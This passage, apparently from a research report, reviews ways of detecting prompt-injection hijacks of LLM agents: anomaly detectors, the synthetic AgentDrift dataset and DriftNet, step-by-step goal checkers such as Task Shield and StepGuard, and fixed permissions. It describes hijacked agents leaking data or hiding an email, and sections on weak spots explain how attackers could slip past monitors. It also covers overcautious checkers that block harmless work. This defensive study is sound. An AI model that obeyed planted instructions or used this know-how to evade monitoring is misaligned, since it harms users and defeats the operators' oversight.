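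If both probabilities were exact, an alarm at $M_t \ge 1/\alpha$ would have at most an $\alpha$ chance of going off at any point in a successful run. For a 5% limit, the threshold is 20. The limit is useful for an agent because it covers the whole run, however many times the monitor checks it.

In practice the probabilities are estimates, so Sadhuka and colleagues record the highest ratio reached in each of a separate set of successful runs and set the threshold from those values. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out that this weakens the guarantee, which then holds only with high probability over the choice of those runs. Stricter limits also require many more runs. By the paper's formula, 59 successful runs are enough for a 5% limit with 95% confidence, but the 0.01% limit from the earlier base-rate example takes about 30,000.

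The method outperformed simpler thresholds across six datasets and three agents. On one dataset, stopping unpromising runs kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. But the method is designed to detect runs that will give the wrong answer, and a hijacked agent can leak a file and still give the right one. To detect hijacks, a developer would need a score that changes when an agent is hijacked, and past runs labeled as hijacked or not. Even then, the guarantee would cover only false alarms, not how many hijacks the monitor catches, which is the part an attacker can influence.

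Checking repeatedly without such a correction can cause many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared several detectors on streams of evaluation results from language models. A rolling z-test, which the paper calls the industry default, flags any recent average that strays too far from the usual one. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams without drift from one dataset and 67% from the other. A relative of CUSUM with a carefully set threshold kept false alarms under control but missed a subtle real change. A sequential test from the same family as E-valuator's had a false-alarm rate of 3% and caught 97% of the changes in one of the datasets. However, these changes lasted for many observations, while a hijack may last only one or two steps.

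### Detectors trained only on normal runs

Nobody can list every attack in advance, so some developers model only $p_0$. They train a detector on normal runs and treat behavior that fits $p_0$ poorly as suspicious.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a small neural network on 5,752 normal runs. Its input is the user's task and the list of the agent's steps, written either as short commands ("Check roaming charges") or as structured tool calls. One part of the network turns the task into 128 numbers, and another reads the steps in order and turns them into 128 more. Training makes the two sets of numbers similar when the task and steps come from the same run and different when they don't. A third part reconstructs the steps from their 128 numbers, and does so less accurately when their order is unusual. A run can therefore look anomalous because its steps don't suit the task or because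 they don't form a coherent sequence.

Reading the steps in order was important. Advani first averaged the steps' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) and ran standard outlier detectors on the result. None reached 0.70 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. They did poorly because one bad step among many good ones hardly changes the average. The full network, which reads the steps in order, reached 0.92. It takes 32 milliseconds per run, while the language-model judges in the comparison took at least 557, though the best judge scored slightly higher, at 0.95.

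The anomalies in that test were one to three wrong steps that GPT-5 had inserted into good runs, such as closing the music app halfway through a task about finding music, rather than hijacks. Advani also tried the network on 3,802 runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark. It flagged 86% of them, but the set contained no normal runs, so this test couldn't measure false positives. On the synthetic data, the reported precision and recall imply that the network flagged about one normal run in twenty. It also did worse on long runs, with an F1 of 0.96 for runs of 2 to 5 steps and 0.87 for those of 11 or more, because it compresses every run, whatever its length, into 128 numbers. The network classifies only whole runs, so an operator would still have to find the bad step.

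*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns explicit rules instead. It needs only a log of the tool calls, with their inputs, outputs and order, which a company can collect without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. It works out from normal logs which tools have to follow which others and which can trade places. One test agent, for example, directs patients to hospital departments. The agent always looks up the symptoms first, but it can send a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress to orthopedics and then psychiatry, or the reverse. TraceAegis therefore splits each run into smaller units whose order is stable, such as "look up symptoms, analyze, orthopedics". A language model then summarizes the conditions under which each unit occurred, such as knee or arm pain leading to orthopedics.

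A new run passes only if every unit in it has appeared in earlier runs and the unit's conditions hold. Sending a patient to a department before looking up the symptoms fails because of the order. Sending someone with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department follows a familiar order but fails because the conditions don't hold.

The results depend on the language model that applies the rules. With DeepSeek-V3, the system reached an F1 of 0.965 on the hospital agent and 0.932 on a purchasing agent, compared with 0.814 and 0.739 with the smaller Gemma-3-27B. The published precision and accuracy imply that it flagged about 3% of the normal hospital runs with DeepSeek-V3 and over a third with Gemma. On the hospital agent, the system caught 148 of the 150 anomalies that kept to a familiar order of tools, while DeepSeek-V3 without the rules caught 113.

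Liu and colleagues also tested the system on attacks that a technology company's security team had made against one of the company's own agents, which looks for vulnerabilities in code. In one attack, the team hid instructions in a configuration file in a public repository. When the agent fetched the file, it either wrote its report before verifying the results or ran a script that opened an outside connection instead of following an ordinary link. The system caught 132 of 140 such deviations. This is probably the best evidence that the approach can catch real injections, though Liu and colleagues don't say how many false alarms it raised on the company's normal runs.

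The company's agent always goes through the same five stages, which suits the method well. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) objects that the system needs labeled templates for each scenario. A general assistant that plans a trip in the morning and sorts receipts in the afternoon would keep producing units nobody had seen before. The email run from earlier in this report has the opposite problem, because any log of normal email runs would contain many cases of an agent searching an inbox, opening two messages and marking one as read.

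### Learning from labeled hijacks

A developer with examples of hijacks can estimate both sides of the comparison. The largest collection described here is *AgentDrift*, with 12,536 runs and a label on each of their 71,024 steps. Pinjari and Saint-Germain had one language model, Llama-3.3-70B, write all of it. The model generated each complete run from a single request, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, the tools' results, and the labels, so the dataset contains invented hijacks rather than recordings of real ones.

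The runs cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. The model wrote each one from a task, a fictional user with an employer and a few contacts, and instructions for the kind of run. Besides the resisted injections and look-alikes already mentioned, the set has 4,000 ordinary runs and 5,536 hijacked ones. In one hijacked run, the user asks about a loan. The tool that looks up the fees also returns a made-up policy that requires sending the customer's sensitive information to an outside address for "verification", and the agent adds that address as a beneficiary. In one look-alike, an email asks for a document to go to the audit address of the user's own company, and the agent's summary mentions a $5,000 payment to a supplier. Everyone involved is a colleague and every action matches the request, although both details sound like signs of an attack.

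A program rejected any run that used a tool outside its domain or had its labels in an impossible order. About a fifth of the 15,900 candidates failed, mostly because they used a forbidden tool. Banking was the extreme case, with only 256 of 2,416 attempts at a full hijack passing, because its agent has no tool for sending messages and the model kept trying to forward stolen data by email. Pinjari and Saint-Germain then read 1,200 runs themselves and judged the labels correct in 99.6% of them. Under an early version of the instructions, which described the labels loosely, the labels on hijacked runs were correct less than one time in ten.

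A simple baseline was trained to test whether crude clues were enough to detect a hijacking. It used six features of each run, such as the number of outside recipients and the number of suspicious words, and had no information about the order of the steps. About a fifth of the hijacked runs contain no outside recipient, outside link or suspicious word.

*DriftNet*, the detector that Pinjari and Saint-Germain built on this collection, does use the order of the steps. It writes out each step as text (the tool, the reasoning, the arguments and the result), and a ready-made sentence encoder, which training doesn't change, turns that text into 768 numbers. Four more numbers indicate whether the tool call's arguments contain an email address, whether any address is outside the user's organization and contacts, how prominent outside addresses are, and whether there is a link to an outside site.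 These four depend only on what the agent did. In the loan run, they are all zero at step 3, when the planted policy arrives, and they change at step 4, when the agent acts on it.

A small Transformer, the type of network language models use, then combines the steps. It has three layers and about 1.8 million parameters, about 2,000 times fewer than StepGuard, a language model trained to judge single actions. Each layer lets every step draw on information from all the others. One output head averages over the steps and gives the probability that the run is hijacked, and a second assigns each step one of the four labels used for the email run. Resisted injections make up only 2% of steps, so in training a mistake on one of them counts about 35 times as much as one on a benign step.

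Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested *DriftNet* once, on 1,722 runs whose tasks hadn't appeared in training, and retrained the simple baseline on the same data:

| Kind of run | Runs | Flagged by the baseline | Flagged by *DriftNet* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijack | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed hijack | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Ordinary | 525 | 9.0% | 1.5% |
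| Resisted injection | 218 | 17.0% | 0% |
| Look-alike | 204 | 8.3% | 2.9% |

*DriftNet*'s F1 is 0.983, against 0.678 for the baseline. The baseline is good at detecting full hijacks, where suspicious actions accumulate until the end of the run, but nearly useless when only one or two occur among normal steps. It also flags runs where the agent resisted an injection almost twice as often as ordinary runs, because the suspicious words appear whether or not the agent obeys the injection.

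Two scores measure how well the detector locates a hijack. Exact match, for the injection point, is 1 if the detector marks precisely the right step and 0 otherwise, with no credit for a near miss. For the hijacked steps, if $H$ is the true set and $\hat{H}$ the set that the detector marks, the overlap is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\hat{H} \cap H|}{|\hat{H} \cup H|}$$

Intersection over union measures overlap as the number of steps that are both marked by the detector and hijacked, divided by the number that are either. In the email run, the hijacked steps are 4 and 5. A detector that marks only step 5 scores 1/2, and one that marks steps 3, 4 and 5 scores 2/3. The measure penalizes both missing a hijacked step and marking a step that wasn't hijacked, which suits an operator who has to decide what to undo. *DriftNet* found the exact injection point in 98.7% of hijacked runs, and its average overlap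 was 0.979. Delayed hijacks were again the hardest, at 94.9% and 0.936.

### How much DriftNet's scores prove

Pinjari and Saint-Germain took some care not to overstate their results. They tried twenty versions of the network, which all scored within 0.011 of each other on separate validation data, and they used the test data only once. The main doubts concern the collection itself, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain documented most of them.

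The runs are very short, at 3 to 11 steps with an average of 5.67, and the attacks come at predictable places. The injection point is step 3 in 2,850 of 3,136 full hijacks, and step 2 in all but 3 of 2,400 partial and delayed hijacks. A rule based only on which of the three patterns a run followed, without any of its text, could identify the injection point correctly in about 95% of the hijacked runs. *DriftNet* beats that rule on full hijacks, where always guessing step 3 would be right about 91% of the time, so it must be using more than position. But a score of 98.7% is much less impressive compared with 95% than on its own.

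The fictional users can also reveal whether a run was hijacked. Because of how the generating jobs ran, most users in four of the five domains appear in only one kind of run. Pinjari and Saint-Germain built a lookup that finds the same user in the training data and repeats that user's most common category. Without any information about what the agent did, it correctly identified whether a run was hijacked 86.9% of the time on the data *DriftNet* used, compared with 55% for always giving the more common answer. *DriftNet*'s sentence encoder receives names and addresses as part of the text, so the network could also learn to classify runs by their users.

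They argue that this can't explain how well the network locates hijacks, since a user's identity doesn't determine which step is the injection point. That seems too strong, because in those four domains identity often reveals the kind of run, including the hijack pattern, and the pattern nearly determines the injection point.

The best evidence against this comes from email, where the same 47 users appear in every kind of run, so the lookup does worse than always giving the more common answer. *DriftNet* still has an F1 of 0.990 on email, slightly higher than its overall score, so the leaked identities probably aren't the main reason it does well. But email has the same fixed positions and stock phrases as the other domains. More than a quarter of all the planted texts name an address at ext-audit.com, an invented domain, and three-quarters of the look-alikes mention $5,000. Pinjari and Saint-Germain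 recommend a run with names replaced by placeholders and a test on users who never appear in training, either of which would settle more of this.

*DriftNet* raised no false alarms in the 218 runs where the agent resisted the injection, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.4%. More importantly, the instructions for these runs required the agent to explain in its reasoning exactly why it was refusing. These explanations average 54 words, several times the length of a typical thought in the collection. Hijacked agents had to write as though they believed the planted text, and agents that recovered had to name what had gone wrong. *DriftNet* uses all of this reasoning as input. A real agent may carry on with its task without mentioning the injection, and many companies never see its raw reasoning, so resisting could be much harder to distinguish from obeying outside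 the collection.

The same model generated every run, and nobody has shown that the detector works on another model's runs or on real traffic. Pinjari and Saint-Germain also didn't test the detector against attackers trying to evade it.

The scores also don't show that *DriftNet* could detect a hijack live, because the network labels each step using the whole run. In a delayed hijack, it can mark step 2 as the injection point because step 4 shows the agent obeying. A live monitor at step 2 wouldn't have that evidence yet. Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest running the network again after each new step, which its design allows, but they leave this to future work. Even then, the network as built could score a payment only after it had gone through, because the text of each step includes the result of the tool call. Someone could leave the result blank and score the call beforehand, but the training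 data contains no steps like that.

None of this matters much for an investigation after the fact, where the complete log is available and a list of suspect steps saves time. False alarms are more likely to be the problem there. *DriftNet*'s recall of 98.5% and false-positive rate of 1.5% are close to those of the monitor in the earlier base-rate example, so if one run in 10,000 is hijacked, fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real. Raising the threshold wouldn't help much, since 12 of its 14 false alarms had a predicted probability above 0.99.

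### Breaks without hijacks, and hijacks without breaks

Agents often change course for reasons unrelated to an attack. A coding agent whose tests fail stops editing and starts reading logs. If a website is down, a shopping agent may search for another seller. When an agent's history no longer fits in the model's input, many agent programs replace it with a summary, and the agent may then reopen files it had already read. A request to book a flight and a hotel and email a colleague will produce three stretches of quite different tool calls. Basic CUSUM assumes one steady pattern of normal behavior, so each of these events would raise its score.

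An agent's own mistakes also cause breaks in its behavior. *TrajAD* (2026) looked for steps where an agent had gone wrong without an attacker involved, and found that general-purpose language models struggled to tell these runs from normal ones. A detector trained for the task did better. For a security team looking for attacks, though, alarms about ordinary mistakes are false alarms that it still has to investigate.

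*DriftNet*'s 14 false alarms came mostly from coding and web browsing, where security patches, cleanup commands and log inspection can resemble what an attacker does after getting in, and legitimate browsing also leads to unfamiliar sites. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* cites a classifier that did much worse, flagging 66.7% of benign data after being trained on 35,000 synthetic runs.

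Training on more varied normal runs reduces false alarms, because replanning and recovery from errors then count as normal too. But in the CUSUM formula, the more kinds of behavior $p_0$ covers, the more probability it gives to actions that an attacker might want, and the smaller the divergence $D$ becomes. Hijacks then take longer to detect or are missed altogether.

An attacker can choose an action that is also common in normal runs. Suppose the email assistant marks a message as read after opening it in 30% of normal runs, and an injection makes it do so every time. The hijacked action then adds log(1/0.3), or 1.2, to a score that must reach 9.2 to trigger the alarm. To trigger the alarm by itself, an action would have to occur at that point in fewer than one in 10,000 normal runs.

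In its test, *DriftNet* missed 12 hijacked runs, 11 of them partial or delayed hijacks. In 11 of the 12, the hijacked actions stayed inside the user's own systems (freezing a card, moving an email to a folder or running a test), so the four numbers about outside addresses did not help detect them. The network gave all but one of these runs a probability of hijacking below 0.12. The data partly explains the misses, because in 9 of the 12 the step labeled as the injection point contained no readable instruction. Still, an attacker would have a better chance of evading this detector by acting only inside the user's own systems.

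Attacks that change only a detail can be just as hard to detect. If an agent that pays invoices uses the attacker's account number instead of the supplier's, it still calls the same tools in the same order, so a monitor that looks only at the order would miss the switch. Checking whether the agent has paid the account before would catch it, but would also flag the first payment to every new supplier. *AgentDrift* provides little evidence of how often such false alarms would occur. Only 9.9% of its look-alikes involve an outside recipient, about the same share as in its ordinary runs, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain list harder look-alikes, in which the user does want something sent to a stranger, as future work.

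The omission in the email run gives such a monitor even less to score, because the summary is only one item shorter, as it would be if one fewer urgent email had arrived.

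## Checking each step against the user's goal

A monitor can compare each action with what the user asked for. Unlike anomaly detection, this doesn't require a baseline of the agent's normal behavior, so it also works for an agent that does something different every day. If a user asks for an email to Alice and the agent writes to Bob, the sequence of tool calls looks normal, but the recipient doesn't match the request.

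### The check on the email run

The program that runs the agent stores the user's request before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, the program holds the call and sends it to a second language model, the checker, along with the request. Some developers also send the agent's reasoning or the results of its earlier calls. The program prompts the checker to judge whether the proposed call serves the request. If the answer is yes, the program executes the call. If the answer is no, the program can block the call, tell the agent to try something else, or ask the user. Because the check comes before the action, it can prevent even the first hijacked step.

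In the email run, the stored request is to check for urgent emails. The table compares the likely verdicts of two checkers. The first receives only the request and the proposed action, and the second also receives the results of earlier calls.

| Step | Proposed action | Request and action only | With earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for unread mail | Allow | Allow |
| 2 | Open the contract email | Allow | Allow |
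| 3 | Open the marketing email | Allow | Allow |
| 4 | Mark the contract email as read | Unclear | Block, because only the marketing email called for it |
| 5 | Write a summary without the contract | Allow | Block, because an urgent email is missing |

The user's request doesn't make clear whether the first checker should allow the call at step 4. The user asked the agent to check the inbox, not change it, so a strict checker would block the call. But many assistants mark an email as read after opening it, and blocking this every time would interrupt a lot of harmless runs. Asking the user would work well here, because a question about the contract email would tell them that it exists. If the program sends the checkers only tool calls, neither can check the summary at step 5, because it isn't a tool call.

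In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) argue that a checker should look for actions that don't serve the user's tasks, rather than for harmful ones. In their example, a user wants the preparation steps for spaghetti carbonara from a menu, and a line in the menu's footer tells assistants to give instructions and costs for every dish. A filter for dangerous content would be unlikely to flag that line, but following it wouldn't serve the user's request, which was about only one dish.

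### What the checkers read

Four systems show how much the designs can differ:

| System | What the checker receives | When it runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | Every message, including tool results | On each message | Extra language-model calls for every message |
| AlignmentCheck (Meta) | The whole run so far, including the agent's reasoning | During the run | A large model has to read the run |
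| User Alignment Critic (Google) | The user's goal and metadata about the proposed action | Before each action | Not published |
| StepGuard | The request, tool descriptions, earlier actions and results, and the proposed action | Before each tool call | 0.6 seconds per call |

Task Shield uses a language model to extract every instruction from each new message, including instructions in tool results and in the agent's own plans. For each instruction $e$, the model gives a score $c(e,t)$ between 0 and 1 for how much it helps with each of the user's requests $t$. Task Shield adds up the scores:

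$$C(e) = \sum_{t \in T_u} c(e,t)$$

Here $T_u$ is the set of the user's requests, and an instruction fails the check if its total score is zero. If the user wants a meeting room, looking up available rooms gets a high score, even though it doesn't book one. If the user wants to share the project budget, searching recent files gets a medium score because it's a reasonable way to try to find the budget.

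A threshold of zero lets such preparatory steps through, but it also lets through anything the model scores as even slightly helpful. In the email run, marking a message as read might get a small positive score just for being part of handling email. The total can only grow as the user adds requests, so a long list gives an irrelevant instruction more chances to pass.

If an instruction in a tool result fails the check, Task Shield gives the agent the result with a warning and a reminder of the user's requests. In the email run, it could therefore raise an alarm when the marketing email arrives at step 3, before the agent acts on it. If the agent proposes a misaligned call anyway, Task Shield blocks it and asks for another.

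AlignmentCheck is one of three safeguards in LlamaFirewall, an open-source package for agent developers (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025, *LlamaFirewall*). AlignmentCheck uses a prompt with a few worked examples to have a language model compare the agent's run with the user's stated objective (Meta, *AlignmentCheck* documentation). According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the model is Llama 4 Maverick, and LlamaFirewall stops the agent if its text or tool calls drift from that objective.

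Google took nearly the opposite approach for its Chrome agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, that never receives unfiltered web content. A web page therefore can't influence the critic directly, but the critic also can't use the page to check why the agent chose a particular click. It can only approve or reject each action. After a rejection, the agent gets feedback and plans again, and after repeated failures the agent can return control to the user.

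In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, specifically to judge agents' actions. The model, also called StepGuard, reports whether an action is safe and, separately, whether the context contains a source of risk. It can therefore flag a planted instruction and still approve the next action if the agent is ignoring that instruction.

To teach the guard the difference, Zheng and colleagues had a language model write training runs in groups of four. In the first, the agent takes an unsafe action at a chosen step. The next two begin with the same steps, but in one the agent refuses the risky action, and in the other it notices the risk and finds a safe way to continue. The fourth uses the same tools without an attack, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat every payment, for example, as suspicious.

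After training on these examples, the guard flagged 91.1% of unsafe cases but approved only 69.3% of safe ones. Zheng and colleagues then added a round of reinforcement learning, with larger updates for whichever kind of case the guard was getting wrong more often. This raised the share of safe cases it approved to 78.4% but lowered the share of unsafe cases it flagged to 86.4%.

### How many attacks they stop

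Most evaluations of these systems use the AgentDojo benchmark, which simulates workplace agents and has 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. An attack succeeds if the agent achieves the attacker's goal. The table's last two columns give the share of the user's tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.

| Checker | Benchmark | Attacks that succeed without it | With it | Tasks completed without it | With it |
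|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield (GPT-4o) | AgentDojo | 47.7% | 2.1% | 69.1% | 73.2% |
| Task Shield (GPT-4o-mini) | AgentDojo | 27.2% | 2.2% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| AlignmentCheck alone | AgentDojo | 17.6% | 2.9% | not given | not given |
| All of LlamaFirewall | AgentDojo | 17.6% | 1.75% | 47.7% | 42.7% |
| StepGuard | AgentDojo | 25.1% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| StepGuard | AgentDyn | 21.2% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% |

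The LlamaFirewall figures come from *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026), a blog post that summarizes Meta's results. Parker gives no accuracy figures for Chrome's critic. Readers can't use the rows to rank the checkers, because the agents differ and some follow injections far more often than others even without a checker. The reduction in successful attacks is a fairer comparison. On AgentDojo, it is about 96% for Task Shield with GPT-4o, 95% for StepGuard and 84% for AlignmentCheck alone.

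These reductions are only a rough substitute for recall, because a checker can also help an agent without detecting anything. Jia and colleagues tested a much simpler defense that only repeats the user's request to the agent. With GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 27.8% and raised the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 69.1% to 84.5%. Task Shield's warnings also remind the agent of the request, so some of its benefit probably comes from the reminder.

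With Task Shield protecting a GPT-4o agent, 13 of the 629 attacks still succeeded, and the rates for the four groups of tasks imply that 9 of those were in banking. Most may have been in banking because an attacker's transfer is easy to mistake for part of a task that already involves transfers. Jia and colleagues ran each case only once, on one benchmark and one family of models, because the extra model calls were expensive. They acknowledge that attacks designed with knowledge of Task Shield might get past it. Zheng and colleagues say their tests don't cover adaptive attackers.

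AgentDojo also doesn't directly measure how often a checker flags a legitimate action. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that AlignmentCheck had a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 2.5% on a private dataset. If both rates held for whole runs and one run in 10,000 were hijacked, only about one alarm in 300 would be real. Chennabasappa and colleagues described the check as "still experimental" in April 2025, though Meta was already using LlamaFirewall in production.

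The best public evidence on StepGuard's false alarms comes from 100 runs in an NVIDIA dataset. Zheng and colleagues read each run and labeled it by what the agent did. Fifty runs were unsafe, 25 were ordinary, and 25 contained an attack that didn't lead to unsafe behavior. StepGuard flagged 44 of the 50 unsafe runs and 12 of the 50 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 24%. That is far above AlignmentCheck's 2.5%, but half of the safe runs contained an attack, which makes them harder to judge. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many of the 12 false alarms were in runs with attacks, so it isn't clear how well StepGuard distinguishes failed attacks from successful ones.

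Despite the many false alarms in the NVIDIA test, agents on AgentDojo completed about as many tasks with StepGuard as without it. The two tests use different data, and in the NVIDIA test StepGuard judged whole runs instead of single actions, which may explain the difference. Blocked agents may also often find another way to do the task, so that a false alarm only delays them. The checks themselves add little overhead, requiring about four calls per task and 7% of the total running time.

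How cautious a checker is depends heavily on its training. In one of Zheng and colleagues' comparisons, a version of StepGuard trained with ordinary reinforcement learning stopped 0.3 percentage points more attacks than the final version on both the AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks, but agents' task completion rates were 5.4 and 6.7 points lower, respectively. Other models were much less balanced. In another comparison, AgentDoG, a guard model of the same size, caught 98.8% of unsafe cases but approved only 26.5% of safe ones. The general-purpose model that StepGuard started from approved 98.9% of safe cases but caught only 22.2% of unsafe ones.

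### Language models as judges of whole runs

Judging a finished run is easier than checking a live one, because the judge can see how everything turned out. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models judge finished runs. It used 1,000 generated runs, 497 of them unsafe, averaging nine turns and almost 4,000 tokens. Some risks appear early in a run and take effect only several turns later. Five reviewers checked every run and changed only 5 of the safe or unsafe labels.

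OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, at 76.7%, but labeling every run unsafe would score about 66%. GPT-5.4 caught 87% of the unsafe runs, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a lower F1, at 74.9%, but classified more runs correctly overall. It caught 71% of the unsafe runs and flagged about 18% of the safe ones. An operator who has to investigate every alarm might well prefer Gemini 3 Flash.

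A newer test shows little progress. Zheng and colleagues report an F1 of 71.2% for StepGuard on ATBench and 69.8% for GPT-5.4, which is about seven points below GPT-5.4's score in the original test. The prompts may account for the difference between GPT-5.4's two scores, which suggests that a gap of a few points between models on this benchmark is weak evidence that one is better. Models released since then may do better.

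In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 did much better on two older benchmarks, with an F1 of 92.4% on R-Judge and 90.9% on the security part of ASSEBench. The runs in those benchmarks are much shorter, at roughly 500 and 800 tokens, and involve far fewer tools. Scores from short runs therefore probably overstate how well a judge would do on a long task.

Models built to filter harmful content had some of the worst results on ATBench. Qwen3-Guard found 0.4% of the unsafe runs and LlamaGuard3 found 3.8%. Qwen3-Guard's instructions list categories to look for, such as violence, self-harm and illegal acts, and an email sent to the wrong person fits none of these. This supports Jia and colleagues' argument for checking whether an action serves the user.

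Even when a model recognized an unsafe run, it often couldn't identify the cause. GPT-5.4 named the correct source of risk in only 33.6% of unsafe runs. Three graduate students who labeled a sample of 50 agreed with the official answer 84.7% of the time. The model's weakness is serious for someone investigating a hijack, who needs to know which email or web page to distrust.

ATBench tests more than hijack detection, because its unsafe runs include mistakes that no attacker caused, such as recording a positive COVID-19 test despite a conflicting lab result. It also has no labels for individual steps, so it can't show whether a judge would have raised an alarm in time.

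Harmless content that resembles an attack can be even harder for a judge. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain built *AgentDrift*, they had the model that wrote the runs review each one against a checklist and mark it good or bad. It marked about 10% of the ordinary runs as bad, but 1,494 of the 1,500 harmless look-alikes, often on the grounds that they contained suspicious content and should have been labeled malicious.

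The model was reviewing data quality rather than monitoring an agent, so its 1,494 rejections don't amount to a false-positive rate of 99.6%. It also complained that labels were in the wrong order when a program had confirmed that they weren't. Still, when Pinjari and Saint-Germain read a sample, they found that the model's objections to the look-alikes were mistaken. They conclude that a language model shouldn't verify injection labels without a structural check and a human reviewer.

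### When the request leaves the details open

Checking actions against a request is difficult mainly because most requests leave a lot out. "Share the project budget with stakeholders" doesn't say who the stakeholders are, so the agent has to look them up, perhaps in a planning document. A checker that reads the document can confirm that a name is on the list, but not that it belongs there. Chrome's critic doesn't receive page content, so it would have trouble confirming even that the name is on the list.

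The to-do list mentioned earlier is an extreme case, because the request names none of the tasks. In Jia and colleagues' version, the list contains "pay electricity bill" and "buy groceries". Task Shield is designed to take the list into account, so it should accept both, but it would probably also accept an item that an attacker added to the list.

An attacker can also change the facts the agent relies on without changing the task it carries out. In one of Li and colleagues' unsafe runs, a user asks an agent to assess a company and send the funding decision to a specific contact. One tool returns a false fraud alert, with a note that recommends going ahead without verification, and the agent tells the contact that it has denied the funding. A checker that compared only the action with the request would have to approve this message, because the user asked the agent to send that contact a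 decision.

A developer could avoid some of these problems by making the checker reject any instruction that doesn't come from the user. Such a checker can score very well on a benchmark if all the instructions in the benchmark's documents are attacks. AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark with more open-ended tasks, is meant to expose this shortcut. According to Pinjari and Saint-Germain, its developers found that defenses can score well on fixed sets of tests by ignoring every third-party instruction, even though most such instructions are benign and helpful in practice, like the website's request for a code in the earlier example.

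StepGuard's results fit this concern. It cut successful attacks by 95% on AgentDojo but only by 56% on AgentDyn, where agents also completed fewer tasks. Zheng and colleagues report an average reduction in attacks of 77.3% and an average drop in task completion of 2.8 percentage points across the two benchmarks, but these averages don't show how much the results differed. Every other defense they tested on AgentDyn also lowered the task completion rate, by 3.3 to 18.3 percentage points. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist instructions in third-party content, had the largest drop and stopped about as many attacks as StepGuard.

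Zheng and colleagues don't separate the effect of helpful instructions from other differences between the benchmarks, so the instructions may not be the whole explanation. But a good score on AgentDojo is weak evidence that a checker will work when agents need to follow instructions in what they read.

### Fixing the permissions first

One response is to decide what the agent may do before it reads anything untrusted, rather than judge every action after an attacker may have influenced the agent. Pinjari and Saint-Germain describe two research systems that do this. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, derives the agent's steps and the flow of data between them from the user's request, so content the agent reads later can't change which steps it takes. IPIGuard builds a graph of the tool calls a task needs and their dependencies, and restricts the agent to that graph.

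In the email run, a request to check for urgent messages requires tools for searching and opening emails, but not for changing them. If the program withheld the other tools, the agent couldn't mark the contract email as read at step 4, even if it obeyed the planted instruction. An attempt to use a withheld tool would also be a useful warning sign, although ordinary mistakes could cause such attempts too. But the agent could still leave the contract out of its summary, because writing a summary is part of the task.

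Chrome applies a similar idea to websites. In the design Parker describes, a separate component, also isolated from web content, decides which sites are relevant to the task. The agent can read some of these sites, and can click and type on a smaller set. Google's first version is simpler and tracks only the sites where the agent can do both. Chrome also tries to get the user's permission before consequential actions such as payments and messages, so the user decides some of the unclear cases.

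Jia and colleagues tested a simple filter that gives the agent only the tools its task seems to need. With GPT-4o, 6.8% of attacks succeeded against this filter, compared with 2.1% against Task Shield, presumably because an attacker can misuse a tool that the task requires. Under attack, the agent completed 56.3% of the user's tasks with the filter and 69.8% with Task Shield.

Fixed permissions work best when the user knows in advance what the task will involve. With the to-do list, nobody can decide whether to allow a payment to the electricity company until they have read the list. The program could ask the user to approve the items and then set the permissions, but then the user has to do some of the work they wanted to delegate. Broad permissions avoid the interruption, but they could also allow an item added by an attacker. Fixed permissions are a good way to limit the damage from a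 hijack, but the program still needs a way to check the actions they allow.

### What the agent's reasoning adds

The agent's stated reasoning can show a checker things that the action doesn't. In the email run, it may show whether the agent marked the contract email as read because it had just opened it or because it was following an instruction in the marketing email. In a delayed hijack, the agent might write that it will forward a file after the current step, which would let the checker raise an alarm before the agent proposes the call. Meta designed AlignmentCheck to look for this kind of evidence, including contradictions and changes of goal.

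But a hijacked agent's reasoning can also mislead a checker. In the loan run described earlier, the agent reasons as if the made-up policy were genuine, so a checker that relied heavily on that reasoning might approve the hijacked action.

Any checker that reads untrusted text can itself be influenced by it. Removing tool results from the checker's input doesn't fully solve this if the agent's reasoning stays in, because agents often repeat or paraphrase what they have just read. Google avoids this by limiting the critic to metadata. Parker acknowledges that this gives the critic less context, but argues that approving or rejecting an action is simpler than planning one.

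None of the evaluations above runs the same checker with and without the agent's reasoning, so it's hard to say how much the reasoning helps. Comparing AlignmentCheck's scores with StepGuard's doesn't answer this, because the two differ in model, training and test data as well as in what they read. A cautious developer could require each action to pass a check without the reasoning, then use the reasoning only to look for further grounds for suspicion. This would prevent a persuasive explanation from excusing a bad action, but the checker would also reject harmless actions that look suspicious without an explanation.

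## Re-running the agent to see what is driving it

A monitor can also investigate an action by changing part of the agent's context and running the step again. If the agent proposes the same action without the user's request, the request didn't produce it. If the agent no longer proposes the action once the monitor neutralizes the tool results, those results produced it. The deletion test described earlier is similar, but it removes only the planted text. A real monitor doesn't know which text an attacker planted, so it has to change something it can identify, such as the user's request or all the tool results.

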